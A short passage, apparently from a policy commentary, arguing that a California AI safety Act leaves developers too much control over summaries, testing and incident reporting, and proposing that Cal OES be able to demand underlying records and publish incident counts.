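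So far the Act does more for the first half of that approach than for the second. Developers write the summaries, choose most of the tests and initially judge which events are reportable. Confidential reporting would be easier to defend if Cal OES could demand the records behind a summary and, after a short delay, publish the number of incidents, including those below the current threshold.
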